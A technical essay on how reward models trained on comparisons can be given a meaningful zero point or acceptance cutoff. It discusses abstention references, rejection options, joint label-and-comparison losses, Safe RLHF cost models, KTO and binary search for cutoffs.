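With *β* = 1, a share of 73% means the reward is 1, and 27% means it is −1. If *β* is unknown, so is the size of the reward, but we can still tell its sign from whether the share is above or below 50%.

Raters who never make mistakes also reveal the sign of a step's reward, because they prefer the step to nothing exactly when its reward is positive. In some environments they reveal more. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, one action has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 1 + *γ*. Taking the first action twice ties with taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards.

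Comparisons can reveal the sign of a reward without an empty fragment. If raters compare a fragment of *n* steps with the same fragment plus one more step, the returns differ by *γ*<sup>*n*</sup>*R*, where *R* is the reward of the added step. Raters should prefer the longer fragment if *R* is positive and the shorter one if *R* is negative.

The fragments must differ in length, however. If all fragments have ten steps, adding 1 to the reward of every step raises every return by the same amount, and no comparison changes. Skalse and colleagues find that the zero point is also unidentified when raters compare only complete, infinitely long sequences from the agent's starting states. Those comparisons determine each sequence's return relative to a reference sequence, but not the return of the reference itself. Skalse and colleagues leave to future work what comparisons reveal when fragments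 have a minimum and a maximum length.

These results also assume unlimited data and raters who judge only the rewards inside each fragment. The second assumption seems fragile. If a short clip ends with a robot about to grasp a cup, a rater may give it credit for the grasp she expects to follow. She then values the clip for more than the rewards of its steps, so comparing it with a longer clip no longer isolates the reward of the next step.

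A chatbot's answer can also be a sequence, with each sentence as a step. Comparing an answer with and without its last sentence would show whether that sentence helps. But an answer that begins "Yes, ibuprofen is fine" may be dangerous even if every later sentence improves it slightly. Raters have to compare the opening sentence with no answer at all to discover that the opening does harm.

### Abstention as a reference answer

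A response that declines to answer can play the part of the empty fragment. Raters compare it with the other responses, and the developer subtracts its score from theirs, which removes the offset. For the two prompts from the previous section, the scores would be:

| | Better answer | Worse answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, fitted score | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| First prompt, minus abstention | 3 | 2 | 0 |
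| Second prompt, fitted score | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Second prompt, minus abstention | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Subtracting the score for abstention from each answer's score recovers the true values if, for every prompt, the nurse values an abstention exactly as much as an answer at her cutoff. But an answer can be better than saying nothing without being good enough to meet her cutoff. She might think a mediocre answer is better than none when a patient has chest pain, but worse than none when the question can wait.

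The wording of the abstention also matters, because the abstention is itself a response, unlike a separate "none is acceptable" button. A refusal that tells the patient to call a pharmacist is worth more than a bare "I can't help with that", so replacing one with the other moves the zero point.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) compared abstentions with answers. They took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and paired each with six sets of retrieved passages. Three sets contained the passage needed to answer the question plus nine distractors, and the other three contained only distractors. Four language models answered every question with every set, giving 2,400 responses.

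Another language model labelled each response as an attempt, an abstention or unusable. It also judged whether each attempt was correct, complete and faithful to the passages. A fixed rule then turned the labels into preferences. When the needed passage was missing, an abstention beat any attempt. When it was present, any attempt beat an abstention, and the other labels mattered only when both responses were attempts. Dropping ties left 1,220 preference pairs out of 3,600 comparisons.

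In these data, abstention ranks above every attempt when the passages lack the answer and below every attempt when they contain it, so it doesn't mark a fixed level of quality. If a developer used it as the zero point, a wrong answer that contradicts the passages would get a positive score as long as the right passage was among them. A positive score would show that the question was answerable, which is useful for deciding whether to try, but not that the answer was fit to use. Ranking abstentions above bad attempts even when the evidence is present would bring the zero point closer to an approval threshold.

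The reward model also has to score abstentions fairly. Some models score a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates. If each token contributes −1, a 12-token refusal scores −12 and a 200-token answer scores −200, regardless of quality. Franzone and colleagues divide by length on their legal benchmark to limit this bias toward short responses. They also report that fine-tuning on such preferences improved the ranking of refusals more than that of faithful or complete answers on a general benchmark.

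Repeating the labeling with three other language models preserved 91.7% of the preferences and reversed 1.2%. This shows that the models apply the rule consistently, but not that lawyers would put abstentions in the same place.

### Benchmark texts

Teachers have long compared pupils' writing with sample texts of known quality. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, tested this on 183 texts in which Belgian primary-school pupils described a school to an alien. Two raters scored each text against five benchmark texts, chosen because two experts agreed on their quality. The benchmarks had scores of 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130, with the average one at 100. Another twelve raters, half of them trained, only compared pupils' texts in pairs and picked the better one.

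The benchmark scores agreed closely with the scores from pairwise choices, so comparing texts with a few fixed examples can measure much the same thing as comparing them with one another. But the score of 100 was arbitrary. It marked an average text, and nobody could tell from the scale whether an average text was good enough for a pupil of that age. To use a benchmark text as a pass mark, somebody has to judge that the text only just passes.

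Once they have done that, collecting more comparisons becomes worthwhile. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a text 1 point below a borderline benchmark still beats it 27% of the time, so a single comparison would wrongly accept the text that often. A majority vote over nine independent comparisons reduces the chance of a false acceptance to about 7%. For ordinary comparative judgement between randomly paired texts, Bouwer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which each text needed about 12 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 17 for 0.80.

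More comparisons can't correct a misplaced benchmark. If the experts choose a text that is half a point below the standard, the pass mark will be half a point too low for every text. A benchmark also sets the zero point only for its own task, so the alien essays provide no pass mark for a letter of complaint.

Asking for scores against benchmarks can add another error. Bouwer and colleagues found that these scores bunched towards the middle of the scale, an effect called *central tendency*. For example, if the pass mark is 85 and raters move every score halfway towards a middle score of 100, a text that deserves 80 gets 90 and passes. Asking only whether the text is better than the benchmark at 85 would avoid this.

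### Forced-choice questionnaires

Personality tests sometimes ask which of two statements describes a person better, such as "I finish my work on time" or "I enjoy parties". This makes it harder for job applicants to claim every virtue. But if psychologists score the test by counting how often a person picks the statements for each trait, the counts add up to the same total for everyone, so someone high on every trait can get the same scores as someone low on all of them. Psychologists call such scores *ipsative*. They show whether Ann is more conscientious than she is outgoing, but not whether she is more conscientious than Bob.

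The same problem occurs when the respondent is a language model. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) therefore doesn't count choices in its test of 30 statement pairs, and uses a *Thurstonian item response model* instead. In this kind of model, each statement has a utility for each person, equal to her level on one trait times the statement's *loading*, plus random error. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, also include the statement's average appeal across people. The person picks the statement with the higher utility. Leaving out error and average appeal, her preference for statement 1 over statement 2 is

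$$\lambda_1\eta_1-\lambda_2\eta_2$$

where *η*<sub>1</sub> and *η*<sub>2</sub> are her trait levels and *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> are the loadings. If the loadings are equal, adding the same amount to both traits changes nothing, just as an offset changes no comparison between two answers. Unequal loadings remove this symmetry. Suppose Ann's levels of conscientiousness and extraversion are 1 and 0.5, and Bob's are −0.5 and −1:

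| Loadings of the two statements | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| −0.7 and 0.7 | −1.05 | 1.05 |

The last row has a negative loading because its first statement, such as "I often leave work unfinished", describes a lack of the trait. Bob tends to pick that statement and Ann tends to avoid it. Together with the pair in the first row, this pair gives the sum and difference of a person's two traits, and therefore the level of each.

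These levels are absolute only in a limited sense. The model in Bürkner (2022), *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, sets the population mean of every trait to zero, and so does *Bayesian Thurstonian IRT Modeling*. A conscientiousness score of zero therefore means average conscientiousness. If everybody became less conscientious by the same amount and psychologists refitted the model, the average person would still score zero. An employer can use the scores to compare applicants with one another or with the population, but needs other evidence to decide how conscientious an applicant has to be.

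Accuracy is also a problem. According to Bürkner, tests in which every statement describes the presence of a trait usually leave the scores partly ipsative and too inaccurate for decisions about individuals. Adding negative statements helps in theory, but a job applicant is unlikely to admit to leaving work unfinished when she could say that she enjoys parties. Almost everyone picks the more flattering statement, so the answer provides no information about the traits. The two statements in a pair have to sound equally desirable, which is much harder when one describes a fault.

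Bürkner suggests ways to avoid using negative statements. Test designers can choose loadings that differ as much as possible, and can ask how strongly a person prefers one statement, which gives more information than a bare choice. Measuring many traits also helps, and earlier simulations with up to 30 traits sometimes gave good accuracy without any negative statements. Bürkner concludes overall that comparative tests can be accurate enough for decisions about individuals while reducing faking. This conclusion rests on mathematical results and numerical experiments that treat the properties of the statements as known, so a real test could do worse.

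A simple calculation suggests why more traits might help, although Bürkner considers the explanation incomplete. Suppose the comparisons reveal all the differences between a person's traits but not their average. The best guess for that average is the population average, zero. If the traits are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the typical error of this guess is 0.71 with two traits and 0.18 with thirty. If every pair of traits has a correlation of 0.3, the error with thirty traits is still 0.57. The improvement comes from assuming that few people are high or low on everything, not from the comparisons.

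That assumption would be risky for chatbot answers, since a careless answer may well be inaccurate, incomplete and unclear at once. Raters could instead choose which of two opposed statements fits an answer better, such as "A patient could safely read this" and "A patient should not read this". These choices would locate the cutoff, but only because each is an accept/reject label phrased as a comparison.

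## Adding a rejection option or accept/reject labels

The most direct way to locate a zero point is to ask raters whether responses are acceptable. A developer can add a button for rejecting every response shown, or ask for an accept/reject label on each response. Both methods identify an offset that comparisons alone cannot identify, but they collect different information, and both depend on what raters think they are rejecting.

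### A score for rejecting everything

Rho and Lee adapt the outside-option model from economics. A rater sees a prompt *x* and *J* responses, and either picks one or rejects them all. Each response's utility is its reward plus random noise, the utility of rejecting them all is a threshold *C(x)* plus noise, and the rater chooses the option with the highest utility. If the noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its reward, or of the threshold in the case of rejection.

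Only differences matter, so Rho and Lee subtract *C(x)* from every reward. Rejection then scores zero, and a response's score *R<sub>i</sub>* is its lead over rejection:

$$P(\text{choose } y_i)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R_j}},\qquad P(\text{reject all})=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R_j}}$$

The 1 in each denominator is *e*<sup>0</sup>, the term for rejection. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves *e*<sup>*R<sub>i</sub>*</sup>, so

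$$R_i=\log\frac{P(\text{choose } y_i)}{P(\text{reject all})}$$

A response's score is therefore the logarithm of the odds that raters choose it rather than reject everything. Suppose they pick the first of two responses 60% of the time, pick the second 10% of the time and reject both 30% of the time. The scores are log(60/30), or 0.69, and log(10/30), or −1.10. Adding 5 to both scores would lower the predicted rejection rate from 30% to 0.3%, so the data now rule out that offset.

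If a rater sees only one response, the formula reduces to the logistic function of its score. A positive score then means she accepts the response more than half the time.

The threshold *C(x)* can differ between prompts. Rho and Lee expect raters to be stricter about a factual question than about a creative one, where small errors matter less. Their model learns how far each response is above or below the threshold, not the threshold itself. Two responses to different prompts that both score 1 therefore exceed their thresholds by the same amount, but one threshold may be much higher than the other.

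### What one answer reveals

Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B and makes no mistakes. Three ways of asking her about them would record the following:

| Her opinion | Comparison | Comparison with a rejection option | A label for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are acceptable | A | A | Accept, accept |
| Only A is acceptable | A | A | Accept, reject |
| Neither is acceptable | A | Reject both | Reject, reject |

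A rejection marks every response shown as unacceptable. A choice of A shows that A is acceptable but leaves open whether B is.

More pairs can fill most of this gap. If the nurse saw all ten pairs of her five answers, she would choose A, B and C at least once each and reject the pair of D and E, which would reveal her whole approval set. But she would make the same ten choices whether she accepted four answers or all five, because E loses every pair. Someone would have to show her E alone to learn whether she accepts it.

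When raters sometimes choose the worse answer, the model can also estimate the score of a response that usually loses. In the example above, the response that won 10% of the time got a score of −1.10 because raters rejected both answers three times as often as they chose it. That estimate depends on the assumed noise, as does the size of the gap between two scores in ordinary comparisons.

Rho and Lee follow the same logic when they test a reward model on recorded choices. They label a chosen response acceptable and leave the loser out of the test set. They label every response shown unacceptable if the rater rejected them all. They acknowledge that the choice is only a noisy substitute for true quality. Leaving out the losers also means the test set contains no acceptable responses that came second, which may be harder to classify than the winners.

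### An experiment with film reviews

Rho and Lee tested their model on film reviews, using a program instead of human raters. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a Google language model, to write positive reviews. They then gave it the opening words of 12,000 negative IMDB reviews and had it write two continuations of each.

A sentiment classifier gave each continuation a true score from −1, for certainly not positive, to 1, for certainly positive. A continuation with a score above zero counted as acceptable. To simulate a rater's choice, Rho and Lee added Gumbel noise to the two scores and to a zero that represented rejection, and recorded whichever was highest. They trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices and kept 2,000 for evaluation.

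They then ran best-of-N on 1,000 new prompts. They counted a response as a false acceptance if the reward model scored it above zero and the classifier scored it below zero. False acceptances rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, even though the average true score of the selected responses improved.

The reason is that best-of-N also selects for the reward model's mistakes. Suppose every response to a prompt is unacceptable, and the reward model wrongly gives 2% of them a positive score. A single response is accepted 2% of the time, but the best of 32 is accepted 48% of the time. Rho and Lee argue that false acceptances increase with N in this way on hard prompts, where acceptable responses are rare. On easier prompts, the extra samples also include good responses that can outscore the bad ones.

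Their remedy generates responses in batches and stops when the best score so far passes a mark that rises with the number of samples. To set the mark, they generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts. They called a prompt hard if the reward model gave positive scores to so few of them that a true rate of 5% or more was implausible. At their significance level, this means at most one response in 150. They pooled the scores from the hard prompts and chose the mark *τ<sub>N</sub>* to satisfy

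$$[F(\tau_N)]^N=F(0)$$

where *F(r)* is the share of pooled scores at or below *r*. The best of N responses to a hard prompt then passes the mark about as often as a single response would score above zero. If 99% of the pooled scores were below zero, for example, the mark for 16 responses would be a score that only about one response in 1,600 exceeds. In the experiment, the mark was 0.599 after 16 responses and 0.748 after 32.

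| Method | False acceptances | Acceptable responses turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, mark at zero | 210 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, rising mark | 63 | 548 |
| Two batches of 16, mark at zero | 225 | 73 |

The rising mark cut false acceptances by 70%, while the mean true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The improvement came from the higher mark, because stopping early with the mark at zero let through slightly more bad responses than the baseline. (That version was useful for speed. It took 6.16 seconds on average instead of 7.98.)

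The stricter mark was expensive in another way. A system that stayed silent whenever a score missed the mark would have been silent in 44% of cases, compared with 13% for the baseline. In 62% of those silent cases, it would have been holding an acceptable response. That may be a good trade for medical answers, but the small fall in mean score hides it. (The published counts add up to 2,000 cases for each method, although Rho and Lee describe 1,000 test prompts.)

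### What simulated raters cannot show

The simulated raters chose by the same formula that Rho and Lee then fitted. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn useful scores from 10,000 choices if the formula is right, but not whether people choose this way. A real rater might reject two answers because they bore her, or avoid the reject button because she thinks her employer wants her to pick a winner.

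The simulation also set the rejection score to zero on every prompt. It did not test whether the model can learn a threshold that varies across prompts, which is the harder and more useful case.

The simulated choices were noisy, too. True scores ran only from −1 to 1, while the Gumbel noise had a standard deviation of about 1.3. When both continuations had the lowest possible score, a simulated rater still chose one of them 42% of the time. She rejected both 16% of the time when they had the highest possible score. Real raters could be more consistent, or inconsistent in ways the formula doesn't allow for.

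Raters' choices are likely to depart from the formula when answers are similar. Suppose raters accept a borderline answer half the time when they see it alone, so its score is zero. If they instead see it beside a near-copy, a rater who dislikes one will dislike the other, so they still reject both half the time and each copy wins 25% of the time. The formula then gives each copy a score of log(25/50), or −0.69, which makes the answer look unacceptable only because it was shown twice.

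Rho and Lee consider independent noise a tolerable approximation here, but say that tasks with correlated alternatives need a richer model. A language model's answers to the same question will often be correlated.

*RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows how badly the approximation can fail, using reward models trained on choices by simulated annotators who violated the independence assumption. A model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of test choices correctly. One trained on choices among four responses did worse than random guessing and tended to score GPT-3.5's responses above GPT-4's, although most annotators favoured GPT-4. Adding a rejection option to a pair makes it a three-way choice, so it could cause the same problem. Showing raters one answer at a time avoids this problem.

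### The mistake of balancing the data

Machine-learning developers often resample their data when one outcome is rare. With a rejection option, this moves the zero point.

Suppose raters see two responses at a time. Each response wins 45% of the time, and raters reject both 10% of the time. A developer resamples these records until each of the three possible answers makes up a third of the data. Let *Q* be an answer's real share and *H* its share after resampling. Rho and Lee, citing a 1977 result by the economists Manski and Lerman, give the fitted score as

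$$R'_i=R_i+\log\frac{H_i}{Q_i}-\log\frac{H_0}{Q_0}$$

where the subscript 0 stands for rejection. The first logarithm is log(0.333/0.45), or −0.30, and the second is log(0.333/0.10), or 1.20. Every score therefore shifts by about −1.50. A response with a true score of +1, which raters would accept 73% of the time on its own, now gets −0.50 and looks unacceptable.

All the scores shift equally, so the reward model still ranks the responses correctly. A developer who checks only how often the model picks the better of two responses won't notice the shift. But if she kept a record of the original proportions, she can correct the scores by adding 1.50 back.

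Dropping rejections causes the opposite error. Dropping half of them raises every score by log 2, or 0.69, and dropping all of them leaves the offset unidentified again. Choosing prompts in advance doesn't cause this bias, because the choice doesn't depend on the raters' answers.

Weighting accept/reject labels has a similar effect. If a developer counts each unacceptable example three times, a flexible model will give a response a positive score only if raters accept it more than 75% of the time. That may be what she wants when false acceptances are especially harmful, but a score of zero then corresponds to a 75% chance of acceptance instead of 50%.

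Rho and Lee treat the rejection rate as useful information about the language model that writes the responses. They suggest improving that model if raters reject most pairs, and they suggest that ordinary comparisons may be enough if raters reject very few. The second suggestion seems risky for medical questions, where a rare unacceptable answer can matter more than the ranking of many good ones.

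### Comparisons and labels in one loss

Labels for individual responses can be combined with ordinary comparisons. Let *σ* be the logistic function, and let *a* be +1 if a rater accepts a response and −1 if she rejects it. A developer can then minimise

$$L=-\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\text{labels}}\log\sigma\big(a\,r(x,y)\big)$$

where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the response that won, *y<sub>l</sub>* is the one that lost, and *λ* is a positive number that sets the weight of the labels. An offset cancels in the comparison term but changes the label term, so the labels determine it.

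Take the two prompts from earlier, whose answers have true scores of 3 and 2, and of −1 and −2. Comparisons alone allowed scores of 0.5 and −0.5 for both. Suppose the nurse accepts both answers to the first prompt and rejects both answers to the second, and *λ* = 1:

| Prompt and scores | Penalty from the comparison | Penalty from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.31 | 1.45 |
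| First prompt, 3 and 2 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Second prompt, 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.31 | 1.45 |
| Second prompt, −1 and −2 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The labels favour the true scores on both prompts, but scores of −5 and −6 on the second prompt would reduce the label penalty further, to 0.01. When all the labels for a prompt agree, they show whether its scores should be above or below zero, but not by how much.

The distance becomes identifiable when raters disagree. If training can move a prompt's offset freely, it settles where

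$$\text{number of labels that accept}\;=\;\sum_{\text{labels}}\sigma\big(r(x,y)\big)$$

so the predicted number of acceptances matches the real one. The weight *λ* doesn't appear, because the comparisons exert no pull on the offset. Even a small weight on the labels is enough to fix it in principle.

The weight can still matter for individual responses. Suppose raters accept one answer 90% of the time and another 40% of the time. The labels alone imply a score gap of 2.6, while the comparisons imply a gap of 1. If the comparisons dominate, the scores come out at about 1.2 and 0.2. These scores give the right average acceptance rate, but the second answer's score is positive even though most raters would reject it.

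### Prompts without labels

Labels determine the offset only for the prompts that have them. If a prompt has only comparisons, its offset must come from what the network has learned from other prompts.

This may work well if the labelled prompts are similar to the unlabelled ones. But if the developer has labels for questions about cooking and travel, and only comparisons for questions about medicines, the network might learn that fluent, relevant answers are usually acceptable. It might then give the nurse's five answers positive scores, even if all five are dangerous. The developer can detect the error only by collecting some labels on medical prompts and checking the scores against them.

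### Labels as comparisons with the cutoff

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a joint loss of this kind to train a *cost model*, which scores how harmful a response is. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on the safety labels and the harmlessness comparisons. A higher cost means more harm, and zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

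They explain the label term by imagining a response *y*<sub>0</sub> that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that response *y* is more harmful than *y*<sub>0</sub> is

$$\sigma\big(C(x,y)-C(x,y_0)\big)=\sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

This is also the probability that the loss assigns to the label "unsafe". A label therefore works like a comparison with a borderline benchmark, except that nobody has to write the benchmark and each rater has to imagine the boundary instead.

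Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2008), in *Multilabel classification via calibrated label ranking*, had already used an imaginary option of this kind to sort documents by topic. Existing methods could rank topics by relevance but didn't show where the relevant ones stopped. Fürnkranz and colleagues added an artificial topic, ranked below every relevant topic and above every irrelevant one. Their method trains a classifier for each pair of topics, including pairs with the artificial one. The classifiers' votes produce a ranking, and each document is assigned the topics ranked above the artificial one.

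They prove that comparing a topic with the artificial one is equivalent to training an ordinary classifier to predict whether that topic is relevant. The cutoff therefore comes entirely from accept/reject labels, even though the method looks like ranking. The other comparisons can still correct a classifier's mistake. Suppose the nurse accepts A, B and C, but the classifier for A wrongly rejects it. A still passes because it gets 4 votes by beating the other four answers, while the cutoff gets 3 by beating A, D and E. But C also has 3 votes and now ties with the cutoff, so correcting one mistake may cause another.

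### How well the safety cutoff worked

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds. On held-out data, the models correctly classified 96%, 85% and 86% of responses as safe or unsafe, and correctly ordered 74% to 76% of pairs by harmfulness. The rounds also included deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53% of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before the three rounds and 2.5% after them.

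A version that used only a safety classifier's output as the cost improved harmlessness much less, so the comparisons seem to add useful information about degrees of harm, even though they can't be used to locate the boundary.

The cost model's zero is a cutoff for safety only. Dai and colleagues trained their helpfulness model on comparisons alone, so its scores still have an arbitrary offset. A vague answer about ibuprofen could pass the safety test and still be too unhelpful for the nurse to send.

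Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee, so their training method limits only the average cost. A response with a cost of −5 can then make up for one with a cost of +3. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and warns against it. Even a perfectly placed cutoff doesn't prevent false acceptances if a system applies it only to the average cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the constrained approach to models that also process images.

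*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the joint loss itself is faulty because the comparisons can outweigh the labels, since *k* responses have *k* labels but *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons. In the paper's example, five responses are enough for one labelled safe to be given a cost of +0.1, which counts as unsafe.

The example is weaker than it looks, partly because it holds the cost of a safer response fixed at −0.9. If training could lower both costs together, the model would fit the comparison just as well and both labels better, so nothing would keep a safe response's cost above zero. Dai and colleagues' loss also includes both safety labels with every comparison, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. If the response in the example has as many label terms as comparisons, its cost settles at −0.45, on the safe side, even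 with the other cost held fixed.

Pandit and colleagues' measurements are harder to dismiss. They had experts judge the Safe RLHF system's responses to 1,000 prompts. The system's cost model passed only 94 responses, of which the experts considered 86 safe. Pandit and colleagues' own classifier, trained on 2,500 labelled responses without any comparisons, passed 786, of which 714 were safe. So the cost model passed only 8 unsafe responses but rejected at least 628 safe ones.

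We would expect that pattern if the zero point were in the wrong place for these prompts. Pandit and colleagues attribute it to the cost model's sensitivity to words such as "lock picking", which could also produce it. The test favoured their classifier because they were evaluating a rival method on prompts from their own test set. But it suggests that a safety cutoff can do well on held-out data from its own project and poorly on somebody else's prompts.

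### Desirable and undesirable responses

Labels can also train a language model directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced *Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which needs only single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. It is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

KTO starts from an implicit reward much like DPO's, *r* = log(*π*/*π*<sub>ref</sub>), and gives each response a value

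$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is desirable}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if the label is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

where *z*<sub>0</sub> is the reference point, *β* controls how quickly the value levels off, and *λ<sub>D</sub>* and *λ<sub>U</sub>* weight the two kinds of label. Training raises these values by making desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

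Ethayarajh and colleagues set the reference point to the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which is the average implicit reward of the trained model's own responses. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies KTO to image generators, describes it as an average over all the prompts in the dataset. The reference point isn't a cutoff, because it changes as the language model changes, even if the raters' standards stay the same.

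Only the labels contain information about what raters find acceptable, and they can change the result of training. For the prompt whose two answers have true scores of −1 and −2, DPO makes the answer at −1 more likely because it won the comparison. If raters label both answers undesirable, KTO discourages both, and the probability can move to other responses, such as a referral to a pharmacist.

Still, as with DPO, the sign of the implicit reward doesn't show whether the nurse would accept a response. If those were the only two possible answers, KTO couldn't make both less likely.

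Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In some of these tests, they split each comparison into a desirable winner and an undesirable loser. Splitting comparisons this way can work for training, but it adds no information about the cutoff. In the two-prompt example, it would label the answer at +2 undesirable and the answer at −1 desirable, so half of the four labels would be wrong. *MR-Align* (2025), a later method for making reasoning models more factual, builds on KTO because KTO can use single labels and works well when one label is much more common than the other.

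### "Neither is valid" and "both are bad"

Some datasets already include a rejection option. Rho and Lee note that *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) let annotators answer "Neither response is valid" but removed those records before training. The paper treated the rejections as a data-cleaning problem and so discarded the information that could have determined the offset.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also offers this answer, and its instructions show how much the wording matters. Annotators should use it only for "egregious issues", when both responses are so bad that naming a winner is pointless, and both should have a helpfulness rating of 1 or 2. If both responses could be better but do what the prompt asked without a critical error, annotators should pick one.

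A reward model trained on these rejections would have a zero point, but that point would mark the boundary of egregious failure. If "egregious" means below 2 on the nurse's scale, where her cutoff is 5, the model would accept answer D, which she scored 3 and would never let a patient read. Collecting more data under the same instructions would not move the zero point up to 5.

Public websites that rank chatbots by visitors' votes, such as Chatbot Arena, have offered a "both are bad" button as well as a tie button. If the operator counts both kinds of vote as ties, two excellent answers and two useless ones have the same effect on the ranking. Counting them separately preserves evidence about quality, but a vote for a winner is still ambiguous, because a visitor who dislikes both answers may choose the less bad one, especially if the site's main purpose is to rank models. If 20% of visitors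 press "both are bad", at least 20% disliked both answers, but the true share could be much higher. If the site also asked "Would you send either of these answers to a patient?", a vote for A from a visitor who said yes would count as accepting A too.

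## Placing a cutoff with a small number of labels

A developer who already has a ranking or a trained reward model can often add a cutoff without retraining on labels and comparisons together. Because the order is known, a few well-chosen accept/reject questions can locate the cutoff.

### Binary search down a ranking

Suppose the nurse has ranked 15 responses and is sincere. Her approval set is then the top *k* responses for some *k* from 0 to 15, which leaves 16 possibilities. If she accepts the 8th response, *k* is at least 8, and if she rejects it, *k* is at most 7. Either answer halves the possibilities, and the developer can keep asking about the middle of whatever range remains. If she in fact accepts her top six, the search goes like this:

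| Response shown | Her answer | Values of *k* still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8th | Reject | 0 to 7 |
| 4th | Accept | 4 to 7 |
| 6th | Accept | 6 or 7 |
| 7th | Reject | 6 |

A cutoff can fall in *m* + 1 places in a ranking of *m* responses, and *q* yes/no questions can tell apart at most 2<sup>*q*</sup> possibilities. A search that always finds the cutoff therefore needs ⌈log₂(*m* + 1)⌉ questions, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 4 questions for 15 responses, 7 for 100 and 10 for 1,000.

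Ranking the responses takes many more questions than placing the cutoff. Fifteen responses have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, so no method can guarantee to sort them with fewer than 41 comparisons. The cutoff therefore adds at most about a tenth to the number of questions. *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (2023) describes a voting procedure that also needs few questions. It asks one question about the value of a voter's favourite option, then uses a logarithmic number of comparisons to find every option above a threshold.

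A developer who generates several responses and returns only the best may need even fewer labels. If the nurse rejects the top-ranked response, she would reject the others too, so the developer only has to ask her about that one to decide whether to return anything.

### Wrong answers

Binary search never returns to a range it has ruled out, so one mistaken answer can cause a large error. Suppose the nurse finds none of the 15 responses acceptable but accepts the 8th by mistake. She then correctly rejects the 12th, 10th and 9th, and the search ends with *k* = 8, so eight unacceptable responses pass.

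If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 66% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises this to 89% and requires up to 12 answers. Asking five times raises it to 97% and requires up to 20.

A shorter check is to ask her again about the responses on either side of the cut. This will expose any single mistake, as long as she answers correctly the second time. After one wrong answer, all the later correct answers move the search back towards the response she misjudged, so that response always ends up next to the final cut. In the example, the search stops between the 8th and 9th responses, and the 8th is the one she got wrong. The check takes at most two extra questions, plus a new search if an answer changes.

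Asking the nurse again helps less if she remembers her earlier answer, because she may repeat the mistake. It also can't settle a borderline response that she would accept half the time, although misplacing the cutoff by one such response does little harm. Both checks assume that her standard doesn't drift between questions.

### From a score to a chance of acceptance

A reward score needs a different approach, because the model sometimes misorders responses and raters disagree about them. No cutoff will then separate the acceptable responses perfectly. The developer can instead collect labels for a sample of responses and fit the probability that a rater accepts a response with score *s*:

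$$P(\text{accept}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Here *a* determines how quickly acceptance rises with the score, and *b* shifts the whole curve. The fit has only two unknowns, so it needs far fewer labels than training a reward model. If the same offset affects every prompt, fitting *b* corrects for it.

The developer should test the curve on labels she didn't use to fit it. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on people's ordinary conversations with chatbots, fits a two-parameter curve on half of its test data and measures calibration on the other half. However, that curve gives the chance that the model has picked the better of two responses, so a developer who wants a cutoff has to fit her curve to accept/reject labels instead.

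The cutoff then depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let *C*<sub>FA</sub> be the cost of a false acceptance and *C*<sub>FR</sub> the cost of turning away an acceptable response. If a response has probability *p* of being acceptable, passing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FA</sub>, and withholding it has an expected cost of *pC*<sub>FR</sub>. Passing it is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{FR}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad s>\frac{\log(C_{FA}/C_{FR})-b}{a}$$

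Suppose the fit gives *a* = 2 and *b* = −3:

| Cost of a false acceptance, relative to a false rejection | Required chance of acceptance | Score cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1.50 |
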